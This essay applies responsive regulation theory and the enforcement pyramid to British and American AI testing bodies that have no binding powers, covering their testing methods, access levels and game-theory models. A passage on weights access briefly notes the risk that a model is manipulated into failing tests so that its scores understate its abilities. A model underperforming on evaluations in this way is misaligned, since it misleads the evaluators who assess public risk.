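# Responsive regulation and the enforcement pyramid for AI testing bodies without binding powers

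## AI testing bodies that rely on voluntary access

Several governments run organisations that test advanced AI models for dangers to the public, such as an ability to help with cyberattacks or with making biological weapons. These organisations want to examine a model before its developer releases it to the public. In Britain and the United States, they have no legal power to require access, so developers can refuse. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that two of the leading developers would not give British testers their new models.

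Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation holds that a regulator should begin with persuasion and decide whether to get tougher based on the firm's conduct. The British and American AI testers can begin with persuasion, but they have no legal sanctions to use if it fails.

### What the testers look for

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which produce text and computer code in response to requests. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between testing these models before and after release. In pre-release testing, evaluators try to find dangerous abilities before any user can reach them. After release, they watch for new risks and check that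 the developer's precautions work. Pre-release access is the developer's permission to test a model before release.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's testing body, described its methods in 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It looked first at misuse, meaning whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon or break into a computer network. It also tested whether a model could manipulate people's beliefs, and whether it could carry out long sequences of actions by itself in ways that limit human oversight. Further tests covered how well safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests, withstand deliberate attack.

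The least laborious tests run automatically. A model answers a set of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric that human experts wrote. To test hacking, AISI often uses a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model receives software tools and must find an item hidden in a target computer system. Experts also probe models by hand. In the most laborious studies, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with ordinary tools such as internet search, so that testers can see how much difference the model makes. When a danger is too great to test directly, AISI looks for a harmless task that requires the same skills.

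Testing takes time, and before release only the developer can grant it. AISI planned its work in tiers. A light, automated round took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. Worrying results would lead to another week or two of more tailored work, and a large jump in ability would lead to several weeks of expert testing. Even then, AISI did not certify models as safe, because it thought the science was too young for anyone to give confident assurance that a particular model is safe.

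### AISI and CAISI

The UK government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its work still covers more than deliberate misuse. Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, wrote in a 2025 letter about the institute's work that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. AISI's research areas include how reliably models behave as their makers intend and how models might influence people's views.

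The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff with experience in industry, universities and non-profit laboratories. It has priority use of the government's large research computers. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, its directors in November 2026, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

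The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change came after a September executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Most documents about the centre, including those on its 2026 agreements with developers, use the abbreviation CAISI.

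CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce. Its mandate covers fewer risks than AISI's and more commercial work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the centre towards "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign models, tracks international competition, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST put the spread of AI through the US economy first among CAISI's focus areas, so the centre promotes the industry whose products it tests.

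The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that calls the division "tiny". One director lost the job within days of appointment in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was also acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had the centre's staff reporting informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already reported a plan to transfer three senior officials there.

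Neither body is a regulator. Both are research and testing organisations, and neither licenses models or enforces rules about them.

### What a voluntary agreement contains

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, allow CAISI to evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterward, and carry out related research with the companies. Officials from other parts of government may take part in the evaluations, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, gives regular feedback. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

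Two of the terms matter especially for national security. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see what a model can do when nothing makes it refuse. "Frequently" describes what developers have tended to do, which is weaker than a duty to do it. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret knowledge about weapons or hostile states' methods. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" in such settings, but NIST says only that the agreements allow for it.

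NIST published these terms as a summary, which lists who signed, at what stages testing may happen and roughly what the testers may receive. It does not set a minimum test period or specify which models a company must submit, whether CAISI may publish an unfavourable result, or what happens if a company withdraws. NIST says the drafters left room to respond quickly to advances in AI. This flexibility helps testers keep up with the technology, but it may also make it harder to show that a developer has broken its commitments.

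Even less information was public about a second American arrangement, a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. The White House finalised it in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI had meanwhile stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain models performed, and the first questions from Congress about this came in August, according to ABC News. Outsiders therefore have trouble judging what developers promised or what the testers found.

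### Four binding powers

A binding power is legal authority over a developer. It can take four forms, and a legislature could grant any of them without the others.

A power to demand access or information would oblige a developer to hand over a model, or documents about it, when the testing body asked. This would ensure that the test could take place, but the company could still ignore the result. A power to require changes would let the body act on what it found, for example by ordering stronger safeguards against requests for help with dangerous pathogens. A power to stop a release would keep a model from the public until the developer had dealt with the problem. A company competing closely with others would probably fear this power most, since even a short delay can lose it customers. A power to penalise would let the body fine a company or punish it in some other way. The other powers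 depend heavily on this one, because a company can ignore an order if it loses nothing by doing so.

AISI has none of the four. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it cannot compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill, and that only legislation could change this. CAISI's mandate refers to voluntary agreements and voluntary standards. Either body can tell a developer about a fault it finds, but the developer decides what to do. NIST accordingly lists "voluntary product improvements" among the benefits of its agreements.

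The Associated Press report contrasts AI testing with American car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards. For AI, the European Union has gone further than Britain or the United States. Hurel and colleagues explain that its AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models that pose the widest risks to test them for dangerous capabilities and to assess those risks. An accompanying code of practice commits the companies that sign it to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", though nobody has yet settled what counts as sufficient.

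### What each kind of access reveals

That uncertainty arises because access comes in degrees, which Hurel and colleagues divide into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access adds a full view of them and the developer's records. Google supported the paper financially, and it concerns private evaluators, but the levels apply equally to government testers because they describe what a tester can see. In practice, four kinds of access matter most to AISI and CAISI.

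The shallowest form of access is the public interface, the chat window or software connection that customers use or will use. A tester can use it to find out what an ordinary user could get from the product and whether a determined attacker could get around the model's refusals. But when the model refuses a request, the tester does not learn what it could have done. Testers can also try only a limited number of requests. Hurel and colleagues cite earlier research in which Stephen Casper and others argued that evaluators who see only outputs may mistake what caused them.

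A version without safeguards removes the first of these difficulties. The tester can measure the dangerous ability itself, which matters because attackers may later find a way around the released product's safeguards. AISI counts breaking safeguards among its usual methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. A developer that supplies a version without safeguards spares testers that work, which saves considerable time when the whole test lasts a week or two. But testers cannot use that version to judge how well the product's safeguards work, so a thorough tester needs both versions.

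Testers can learn things from internal documents that they could not learn by querying the model. The documents may include the developer's training methods, the results of its own safety tests and the reasons for its design choices. Testers can use them to compare a company's public claims with the evidence behind them, and to focus their limited time on weaknesses the company already suspects. Access to these documents is also the kind most likely to reveal an alarming test result that a developer kept to itself.

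The deepest access is to the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. With the weights and enough computing power, a tester can observe the model's internal computations, train it further to see whether hidden abilities emerge, and strip out safeguards without the developer's help. This access may also help with a problem AISI raised in 2024, that somebody might manipulate a model into failing particular tests, making its scores understate what it can do. Hurel and colleagues judge that full access probably gives the most accurate assessment of risk. It also carries the greatest risk of theft, and the weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so reluctance to share them need not indicate bad faith.

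Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone examine the models in depth after release. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, this way in 2026. If the weights stay private, testers need the developer's cooperation to examine the model before release and to get more than the public interface afterwards. A developer that dislikes scrutiny could therefore open the public interface to testers a few days before launch, withhold everything else, and still truthfully announce that a government body had examined the model.

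### Two answers to the problem

One view is that testing bodies get access by being friendly to developers. A developer benefits from testers who understand weapons and espionage better than its own staff do, who may find a flaw before an attacker does, and who cannot fine it for what they find. On this view, a threat would only make the company more guarded. Consistent with this, AISI described itself in 2024 as a "constructive partner" to developers, and a spokesman for the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right body to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis". Access has also been substantial. Besides CAISI's 40 evaluations, Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that AISI assessed between 2023 and 2025.

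The opposing view is that access is fragile when no sanction backs it. This view draws on Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, which runs from frequent persuasion at the base to rare, severe sanctions at the top. They argue that firms cooperate most reliably when they know the regulator could escalate. On this view, a body that can only persuade will keep its access only as long as the developer finds it convenient and nobody more powerful objects. Cavanaugh and Camilleri reach a similar judgement about AISI, whose access lapsed for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House asked developers to hold back new models.

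Both views imply that developers will grant plenty of access while testing is only a small burden, so the number of completed evaluations is not evidence for one over the other. The views differ on what a developer will do when a test threatens to delay a valuable launch or reveal something the company would rather keep quiet.

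## How the enforcement pyramid is meant to work

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) wrote *Responsive Regulation* with ordinary regulators in mind, such as those that inspect coal mines and nursing homes and can take offenders to court. They wanted to know how such an agency could get firms to do costly things without constantly suing them. They describe an old dispute in which most scholars of regulation thought companies obeyed the law only under threat of tough penalties, while most working regulators thought persuasion was enough. Ayres and Braithwaite thought each camp was right about some firms some of the time, so the useful question was when to punish and when to persuade. Much of their evidence came from Braithwaite's fieldwork interviewing executives and sitting in on inspections.

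### Climbing the pyramid

The enforcement pyramid in the book has six levels. If an inspector finds a dangerous machine in a factory, she starts at the base by explaining the danger and trying to persuade the manager to fix it. If he does nothing, she sends a warning letter. The next two levels are a civil penalty, which is a fine without a criminal conviction, and a criminal prosecution. If the firm still doesn't comply, the agency temporarily shuts the plant or suspends its licence, and at the peak it revokes the licence. The pyramid narrows towards the top because the agency should need each level less often than the one below. Ayres and Braithwaite care more about this shape than about the particular sanctions, and they note that a banking regulator would need a different set.

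Persuasion comes first partly because it is cheap. An agency that prosecutes by habit pays lawyers with money it could have spent on inspections. Firms that expect punishment also look for loopholes, and the agency writes narrower rules to close them. Inspectors then check for small, visible breaches and miss larger faults. Where technology changes quickly, as it does in AI, detailed rules fall out of date, and the agency has to rely on firms' willingness to respect the purpose of the rules.

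Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite often saw a mine's safety director or a nursing home's head nurse take an inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and show where to find the paperwork. Confrontational inspectors got little of this help. This is probably the most encouraging part of the theory for a body whose purpose is to find things out. But Ayres and Braithwaite add that people inform partly because they fear punishment themselves and expect leniency for helping. People don't have that reason to inform an agency that never punishes.

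The agency escalates when the firm cheats or stalls. A firm that expects to negotiate can gain by holding out, since it postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions. If each delay brings a heavier penalty or more frequent inspections, the firm no longer gains by holding out. Ayres and Braithwaite want the agency to give the firm plenty of warning and enough time to comply before each escalation, so that other firms see the agency as fair as well as determined.

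Once the firm fixes the problem, the agency returns to persuasion and treats the firm as though it had meant well all along. A firm gains nothing by reforming if the penalties continue, so forgiveness gives it a reason to stop cheating. Braithwaite also thinks that managers who receive a second chance are more likely to come to believe in the rules.

A single drastic sanction is a poor substitute for a range of sanctions. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly use it over a minor breach, and the station knows that. An agency with several sanctions of differing severity can nearly always find one that the public would accept for the offence. Similarly, an AI testing body whose only power was to block a release would struggle to convince anyone that it would block one over a late document.

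Ayres and Braithwaite draw another pyramid for whole industries. At its base, the industry regulates itself. If that fails, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. The next level is direct regulation with discretionary penalties, and the top is direct regulation with automatic penalties. Firms have a reason to press one another to comply, because one firm's misconduct could bring stricter rules on all of them.

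### Willing, calculating and incompetent firms

Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, concluded that about 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably obey too, but only if the threat of punishment for the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. Ayres and Braithwaite quote his estimate approvingly. On this view, punishment matters even to firms that are never punished, because they do not want to pay for compliance while a competitor cheats.

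A willing firm needs only a clear explanation of what the agency wants. Threats may make it less cooperative, because managers who believe they are doing the right thing resent officials who assume the worst. A calculating firm complies when cheating would leave it worse off, and it will exploit an agency that only persuades. An incompetent firm may want to comply but not know how, and expert advice may solve a problem that a fine would do little to fix. Regulators also told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who so disliked taking orders that they let the government close their facilities. Fines cannot deter such people, so the agency needs a way to stop them from operating.

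Officials cannot easily tell these firms apart. Braithwaite found that the same manager could be caring one day and ruthless about costs the next, and that a company's behaviour often depended on which manager the inspector met. Many people also behaved better in front of an inspector than their reputation suggested. He and Ayres therefore recommend trying persuasion first with every firm.

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, object that starting with advice wastes effort if the agency already knows that a group of firms ignores it. Braithwaite had already moved some way towards this position. They report that by 2002 he still favoured negotiating first, but wanted the agency to consider a firm's motives and abilities before escalating. Willing firms would get more negotiation, calculating firms would face deterrence, and incompetent or irrational firms would lose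 their licences. This is harsher on incompetent firms than the 1992 book proposed, and it requires officials to judge motives and abilities, which the original strategy largely did not.

### The benign big gun

Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that an agency with heavier sanctions will use them less. If the peak of the pyramid is frightening enough, most firms will settle matters at the base, where the agency relies on persuasion. They warn that without the peak, persuasion will lose much of its force.

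The idea came from a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Braithwaite and the criminologist Peter Grabosky. One cluster of agencies had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, the Broadcasting Tribunal could close a station, and oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig at great expense, yet these agencies rarely even prosecuted anyone. Braithwaite called them benign big guns. He put the theory forward tentatively in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990) and acknowledged that the study could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than others. Their restraint fits the theory, but an agency that had grown too close to its industry to use its powers would show the same restraint.

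Ayres and Braithwaite would keep severe sanctions in the background, because sanctions could spoil the goodwill that persuasion relies on. Psychologists have found in dozens of experiments that obvious rewards and surveillance can weaken people's own motivation, so that they make less effort once the pressure lifts. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer, Smith, who thinks of a way to cheat, briefly pictures trouble with the tax office, and drops the idea because he considers himself an honest man. He never works out the odds of being caught. But when an auditor threatens him over an innocent mistake, he stops thinking about honesty and fights. Ayres and Braithwaite criticise the US workplace safety agency for handing out petty fines with no serious sanction behind them, which in their view annoyed firms without frightening them.

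A firm's beliefs about an agency may matter more than the agency's legal powers. The sociologist Keith Hawkins studied British water pollution inspectors, whose prosecutions led only to trivial fines. The inspectors hinted at terrible consequences and stressed the humiliation of appearing in court. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that such a bluff would last long in a country as litigious as the United States. AISI and CAISI would find it even harder to sustain, since every developer knows that these bodies cannot prosecute.

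### Why punishment matters in a repeated game

Part of the argument is mathematical. The political scientist John Scholz modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating in any single round, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. The firm can comply or evade. The agency can be lenient, overlooking technical breaches by a firm that serves the purpose of the rules, or tough, insisting on the letter of the law. In Scholz's example, a factory reduces its sulphur pollution with a new production process, but a tough agency still makes it install the scrubber the law requires.

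The table shows the firm's payoffs, using the numbers that most often illustrate this game.

| | Agency is lenient | Agency is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Firm evades | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In a single round the firm evades, because evading earns it 5 points instead of 3 if the agency is lenient, and 1 instead of 0 if the agency is tough. Repetition can change this if the agency plays tit-for-tat, meaning that it starts out lenient and from then on is lenient if the firm complied in the previous round and tough if the firm evaded. The outcome depends on how much the firm cares about later rounds. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the value today of one point in the next round. It is low if the firm is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

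A firm that always complies earns 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). A firm that always evades earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + w/(1 − w). Complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which simplifies to w ≥ 1/2.

The firm can also evade once, then comply during the tough round that follows so that the regulator becomes lenient again. Over those two rounds it gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. Complying in both rounds is at least as good when 3 + 3w ≥ 5. Repeating this pattern forever gives the same condition, and no other pattern of evasion does better, so tit-for-tat sustains compliance when w is at least 2/3. For other payoffs, w must be at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S).

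If w is 0.9, steady compliance is worth 30 points to the firm, and alternating between evasion and compliance is worth about 26. If w is 0.6, compliance is worth 7.5 and alternating about 7.8, so the firm cheats every other round. The threshold for w depends on the payoffs. With Scholz's own figures for the factory, whose costs range from $1 million to $4 million, the threshold is one half.

When the agency cannot be tough, the firm gets 5 in every round by evading and 3 by complying, or 5/(1 − w) against 3/(1 − w). Evasion is better for the firm whatever the value of w. A far-sighted firm has no more reason to comply than a short-sighted one, because nothing it does today changes how the agency will treat it tomorrow. Compliance lasts only if R is at least as large as T, in which case the firm would comply even in a single round.

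A weak sanction may not help either. If toughness lowers an evading firm's payoff only from 5 to 4, the firm still earns more by evading forever than the 3 it would get by complying. If toughness lowers the payoff to 2.5, the agency can sustain compliance, but only with firms whose w is at least 0.8.

AISI and CAISI resemble the agency that cannot punish. For them, a developer "complies" by giving early and thorough access. The friendly view of testing then implies that R is at least T, meaning that a developer gains at least as much from the testers' help as from keeping them out. That could be true of most models but not of the one whose launch is most urgent.

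Bad publicity, rather than the agency, could supply the missing two points by making evasion less attractive. When Braithwaite and the lawyer Brent Fisse interviewed executives at companies that had been through scandals, they found that the executives cared deeply about reputation even where profits had not suffered. Conscience can have the same effect. In places where nursing home inspectors never took legal action, Braithwaite still saw for-profit homes agree to expensive improvements. Some managers said they agreed because the law required it, and others because the residents would benefit. A developer deciding whether to give AISI access can have the second kind of reason but not the first, because no British law requires it to do so.

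### Capture and tripartism

In the study of 96 agencies, those that dealt with few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back and hired from that industry were more likely to be cooperative. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the same conditions favour regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the firms they oversee. AI testing fits these conditions rather well, because there are only a handful of developers and testing bodies need staff who understand the technology. Rotating officials would reduce the risk of capture, but it would also break up the relationships that make cooperation possible.

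Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as the weight that an agency gives to the firm's payoff alongside the public's. If the agency's own payoffs mirror those in the table, an uncaptured agency gets 0 by staying lenient with an evading firm and 1 by getting tough, so it gets tough. A captured agency also values the 5 points that the firm gets by evading. If it gives the firm's payoff a weight of a and the public's a weight of 1 − a, leniency is worth 5a to it and toughness is still worth 1. Once a passes one fifth, the agency prefers leniency, even though it may still give the public's payoff nearly four times the weight of the firm's.

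Capture can also do some good in this model, because an agency that cares about a firm's costs is less tempted to harass a firm that already complies. The aim is therefore to keep officials reasonable without letting them excuse evasion.

The proposed remedy is tripartism, which gives a public interest group a formal place beside the agency and the firm. The group sees all the information the agency sees and takes part in the negotiations. If the agency fails to act, the group can sue or prosecute under the same law. In workplace safety, the group can be a trade union, whose safety representative accompanies the inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting and receives the report. Most Australian states had made similar reforms by the time the book was published.

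A firm that wants to avoid punishment must then win over the group as well as the agency. If several groups have the right to act, it must win over all of them, and some activists are practically impossible to buy. Baldwin and Black relay worries that such groups could become "shadow regulators", that people would dispute whom they represented, and that negotiations would stall. To address representation, Ayres and Braithwaite rely on rival groups competing for the seat in negotiations and on members being able to vote out leaders who had sold out. They also accept that tripartism fails where the weaker side lacks money and information, and they suggest that the state pay for that side's experts.

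Tripartism has since become more important to the theory. On his website, Braithwaite presents it as what responsive regulation is about and argues that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. An outside group monitoring CAISI would have little information now, because so few of the centre's agreements and recent findings are public.

### What the tests found

Researchers have tested parts of the theory in Australia, where the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission enforces competition and consumer law. Allan Fels, its chairman from 1995 to 2003, publicised its cases aggressively, and large companies complained of trial by media. In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) analysed a questionnaire that 999 large businesses answered between mid-2004 and mid-2005. The firms fell into three groups, according to whether they saw the commission as threatening,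 unthreatening, or both strong and fair.

Firms that saw the commission as a threat did somewhat more to manage their compliance, for example through internal systems. Those that saw it as both strong and fair managed compliance better and had better attitudes towards the law. This supports Ayres and Braithwaite, but only a minority of firms held that view of the commission, and Parker and Nielsen thought a firm's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator. The survey also recorded opinions and self-reported behaviour at only one point in time, so firms with good compliance systems may have thought better of the commission because their dealings with it had gone well.

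Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, used the same survey to examine how firms perceived the commission's reactions, and their own, during investigations. They tested two versions of the theory. One was tit-for-tat, in which the regulator gets tougher or softer as the firm does. The other drew on restorative justice, in which offenders discuss the harm they have done and try to repair it. Nielsen and Parker found little tit-for-tat in practice. Where it did occur, they found a little evidence that it improved firms' behaviour, but none of the expected effect on attitudes. For the restorative approach, they found clearer evidence of better attitudes but no sign of better behaviour.

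These results weaken the case for a theory whose main attraction is that one strategy should work on both calculating and conscientious firms. They do not refute it, because the regulator seldom used tit-for-tat, which gave researchers little chance to observe its effects. Both analyses also concern a regulator that could take firms to court, so they cannot show what happens to cooperation without that power.

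Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) ran a broader test in *What Works?*, combining 80 effect sizes (standard measures of how much difference an intervention made) from 58 studies of ways to deter corporate crime. They sorted the interventions into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of several treatments. Of the single treatments, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result did not hold across all types of study. Combinations consistently deterred both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues thought this pattern resembled the mix of methods that Braithwaite recommends.

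However, an agency could use a mixture of methods, inspecting, advising and fining firms all at once, without following a pyramid, in which a firm's conduct decides which method comes next. The evidence is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. An evidence map by the research organisation 3ie rates confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues as "low". The same researchers later used their data to criticise their own method in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018). They argued that combining studies in this way is problematic when a field has not agreed on what it is studying. In *In Search of Donald Campbell*, Braithwaite (2016) welcomed the review as long overdue but saw limits in the studies available for most of its tests.

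In 2020, it was still unknown whether responsive regulation outperforms the alternatives on average, or in what circumstances it works best, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), which introduced a review of the international literature from Victoria University of Wellington.

### Objections and replies

Tit-for-tat works only if the agency can see what the firm is doing. Baldwin and Black, who studied enforcement at Britain's environment department, give the example of sea fishing. Inspectors can check only a small share of boats and landings, the quota system relies on crews to report their own catches, and many under-report. In the game above, if the agency notices only a fraction q of evasions, the firm complies only if w × q is at least 2/3. An agency that misses more than a third of evasions therefore cannot make compliance the firm's better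 option, however much the firm cares about the future. AI testers face this problem whenever they cannot tell whether a developer has shown them its strongest model or all the relevant documents. Insiders and union representatives can tell an agency some of what its inspectors miss, which is another reason for tripartism.

Baldwin and Black want regulators to respond to more than a firm's record of compliance. In what they call really responsive regulation, an agency also considers how the firm thinks and operates, what pressures other institutions put on the agency, and how its tools interact. It checks whether its approach is working and adjusts as any of these things change. They acknowledge the worry that all this may take more time and money than a real agency has.

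They also argue that gradual escalation may be wrong where a single failure could be catastrophic, since the agency might need to start near the top. This objection clearly applies to AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Ayres and Braithwaite can allow for this exception, because they present persuasion as the usual starting point and say that none of their proposals suits every case, but it makes severe sanctions more important.

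Many agencies cannot climb the pyramid. They may lack money, evidence or political support, or fear the industry's reaction. Baldwin and Black cite a 2006 British government review that found that many regulators had no serious sanctions. Ayres and Braithwaite had already warned that firms will disregard penalties that an agency lacks the political strength to impose. They sensibly advise giving agencies a range of usable sanctions, but only a legislature can do that. Braithwaite later proposed networked escalation for poor countries whose regulators struggle against powerful corporations. Under this approach, a weak regulator increases the pressure by enlisting other organisations.

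Others object that the theory is unfair. The legal scholar Karen Yeung argues that it makes punishment depend more on cooperation than on harm. A firm that does great damage and apologises may receive a light penalty, while a stubborn firm receives a heavy one for something minor. Discretion also allows favouritism. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) warns that inspectors need guidance or training to apply tit-for-tat consistently. Ayres and Braithwaite would let firms appeal to independent courts and would cap the penalty for each offence by law. These safeguards should prevent the worst abuses, but two firms that did the same thing could still be treated differently.

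*Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (2009) notes that the theory takes for granted that officials can work out which style of enforcement is right, apply it, and control its unintended effects. Even a well-trained inspector may misjudge a firm. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on forgiveness to limit the damage, since an agency that was too tough at first can relent when the firm cooperates. But Baldwin and Black point out that an agency and a firm do not easily return to friendly persuasion after a prosecution.

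Christine Parker described a different difficulty, the "compliance trap", in a 2006 article on the Australian commission's work against cartels. Cartels are groups of firms that secretly agree not to compete. The commission wanted business people to regard such agreements as morally wrong, but political support for that view was weak. When its enforcement carried that moral message, firms felt unfairly stigmatised and resisted. If it dropped the message, firms could treat the penalties as an ordinary business cost. Gezelius (2019) similarly proposes, in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, that tit-for-tat is most likely to work where the law agrees with public morality.

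One reply is that an agency can build support through the way it enforces the law. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, repeats Braithwaite's argument that people accept coercion more readily when officials have tried dialogue first. Fels took the bolder approach of using publicity to win over the public and small businesses, so that large companies would find it harder to get the law weakened through private lobbying. AI testers start from a weaker position than the commission did, because a developer that declines a voluntary test breaks no law. Disapproval therefore depends entirely on whether people think the developer should have agreed.

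The sociologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte think the approach obscures a conflict of interest, because it turns a political dispute between business and the public into a negotiation over compliance. Parker answers that more people should be brought into that negotiation. Workers, customers, investors and campaigners can each put pressure on a company in ways that officials cannot, and they can also hold the officials to account. That defence works only to the extent that outsiders can find out what the agency and the company have agreed.

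Braithwaite has narrowed the "benign big gun" claim, which holds that a severe sanction at the peak strengthens persuasion at the base. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (Braithwaite, 2014) considers research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues on movements that resist governments. Nonviolent movements were twice as likely to succeed as armed ones, and they did worse when a violent faction fought beside them. If the claim were a general law, the option of armed struggle should have made peaceful protest more effective. Braithwaite accepted that the evidence refuted the general claim and no longer argues that a more frightening peak always helps, though fines and lost licences may well work differently from guns.

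## What AI testing bodies can do when a developer refuses

In the enforcement pyramid, an agency with legal powers decides how to respond when a firm breaks the law. A developer that declines a voluntary test has broken no law, so AISI and CAISI have nothing to enforce. *Taking responsive regulation transnational* (Abbott and Snidal, 2013), a paper about international organisations, notes that Ayres and Braithwaite designed their theory for a single agency with clear jurisdiction, extensive information and stringent sanctions. AI testing bodies have no sanctions and depend on developers for much of the information they need.

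The lack of binding powers weakens even the first friendly conversation with a developer. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, describes how a skilled inspector tells a manager that he will not be penalised this time, but that the rules will oblige her to halt production if she finds the same fault again. Once he has said that he understands, he will probably see a later shutdown as fair. An AISI official can be just as lenient, but cannot give a developer the same warning.

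Suppose Larch, an invented American developer, plans to release a frontier model in three weeks. The model is much better than Larch's last one at breaking into computer networks. AISI and CAISI each ask for two weeks to test a version that has no safeguards. A competitor is also about to launch, and Larch's managers fear that the testers will find something that delays the release, so they refuse and instead offer both bodies the public interface on launch day.

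### What AISI and CAISI can do themselves

Both bodies would start by talking to Larch. If its managers worry about delay, the testers could run only a light automated round. If they worry about theft, the testers could work on Larch's own computers. If they doubt that testing is worthwhile, the testers could describe the kinds of fault they have found in other models, as far as confidentiality allows. This may well be enough when a refusal comes from a misunderstanding or a practical problem, but it won't help if the managers understand the request and want to launch first.

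Either body could then make the refusal public. Publicity would hurt Larch only if its customers, investors or staff cared that government experts had not seen the model. The testers would have to explain why Larch should have agreed, because Larch could truthfully reply that it had obeyed the law. Other developers might also tell testers less in future, because they would see that a private conversation could end in a press release.

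A gentler method would be for each body to publish a regular list of the models it had tested before release. Readers could see that Larch's model was missing, and no one would have to accuse the company. But agreements with developers may restrict even this, and CAISI has lately been publishing less about its work.

AISI can also report the refusal to ministers, and CAISI can report it to the Commerce Department or the White House. Politicians have more influence than testers. A minister could call Larch's chief executive, criticise the company in Parliament or propose a law. But the same minister may hope that Larch will build a data centre in Britain, and AISI does not control how hard the minister presses the company.

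After the launch, the testers can examine the model through the public interface and report what they find. A bad result might embarrass Larch into fixing the model, but by then attackers can use it too.

Finally, either body could stop helping Larch. This would be a penalty if Larch valued the help, for instance because government testers know things about hostile states' methods that its own staff do not. Suppose that testing an ordinary model leaves Larch 1 point better off, while testing this urgent one would leave it L points worse off. As in one of the examples of the repeated game, let a point in the next round be worth 0.9 today. If AISI would never work with Larch again after a refusal, Larch would lose 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, or 9 points in total, by refusing. It would therefore accept the test as long as L was no more than 9. If AISI refused to work on only the next model, Larch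 would lose just 0.9 points, and it would refuse the test whenever L was more than 0.9.

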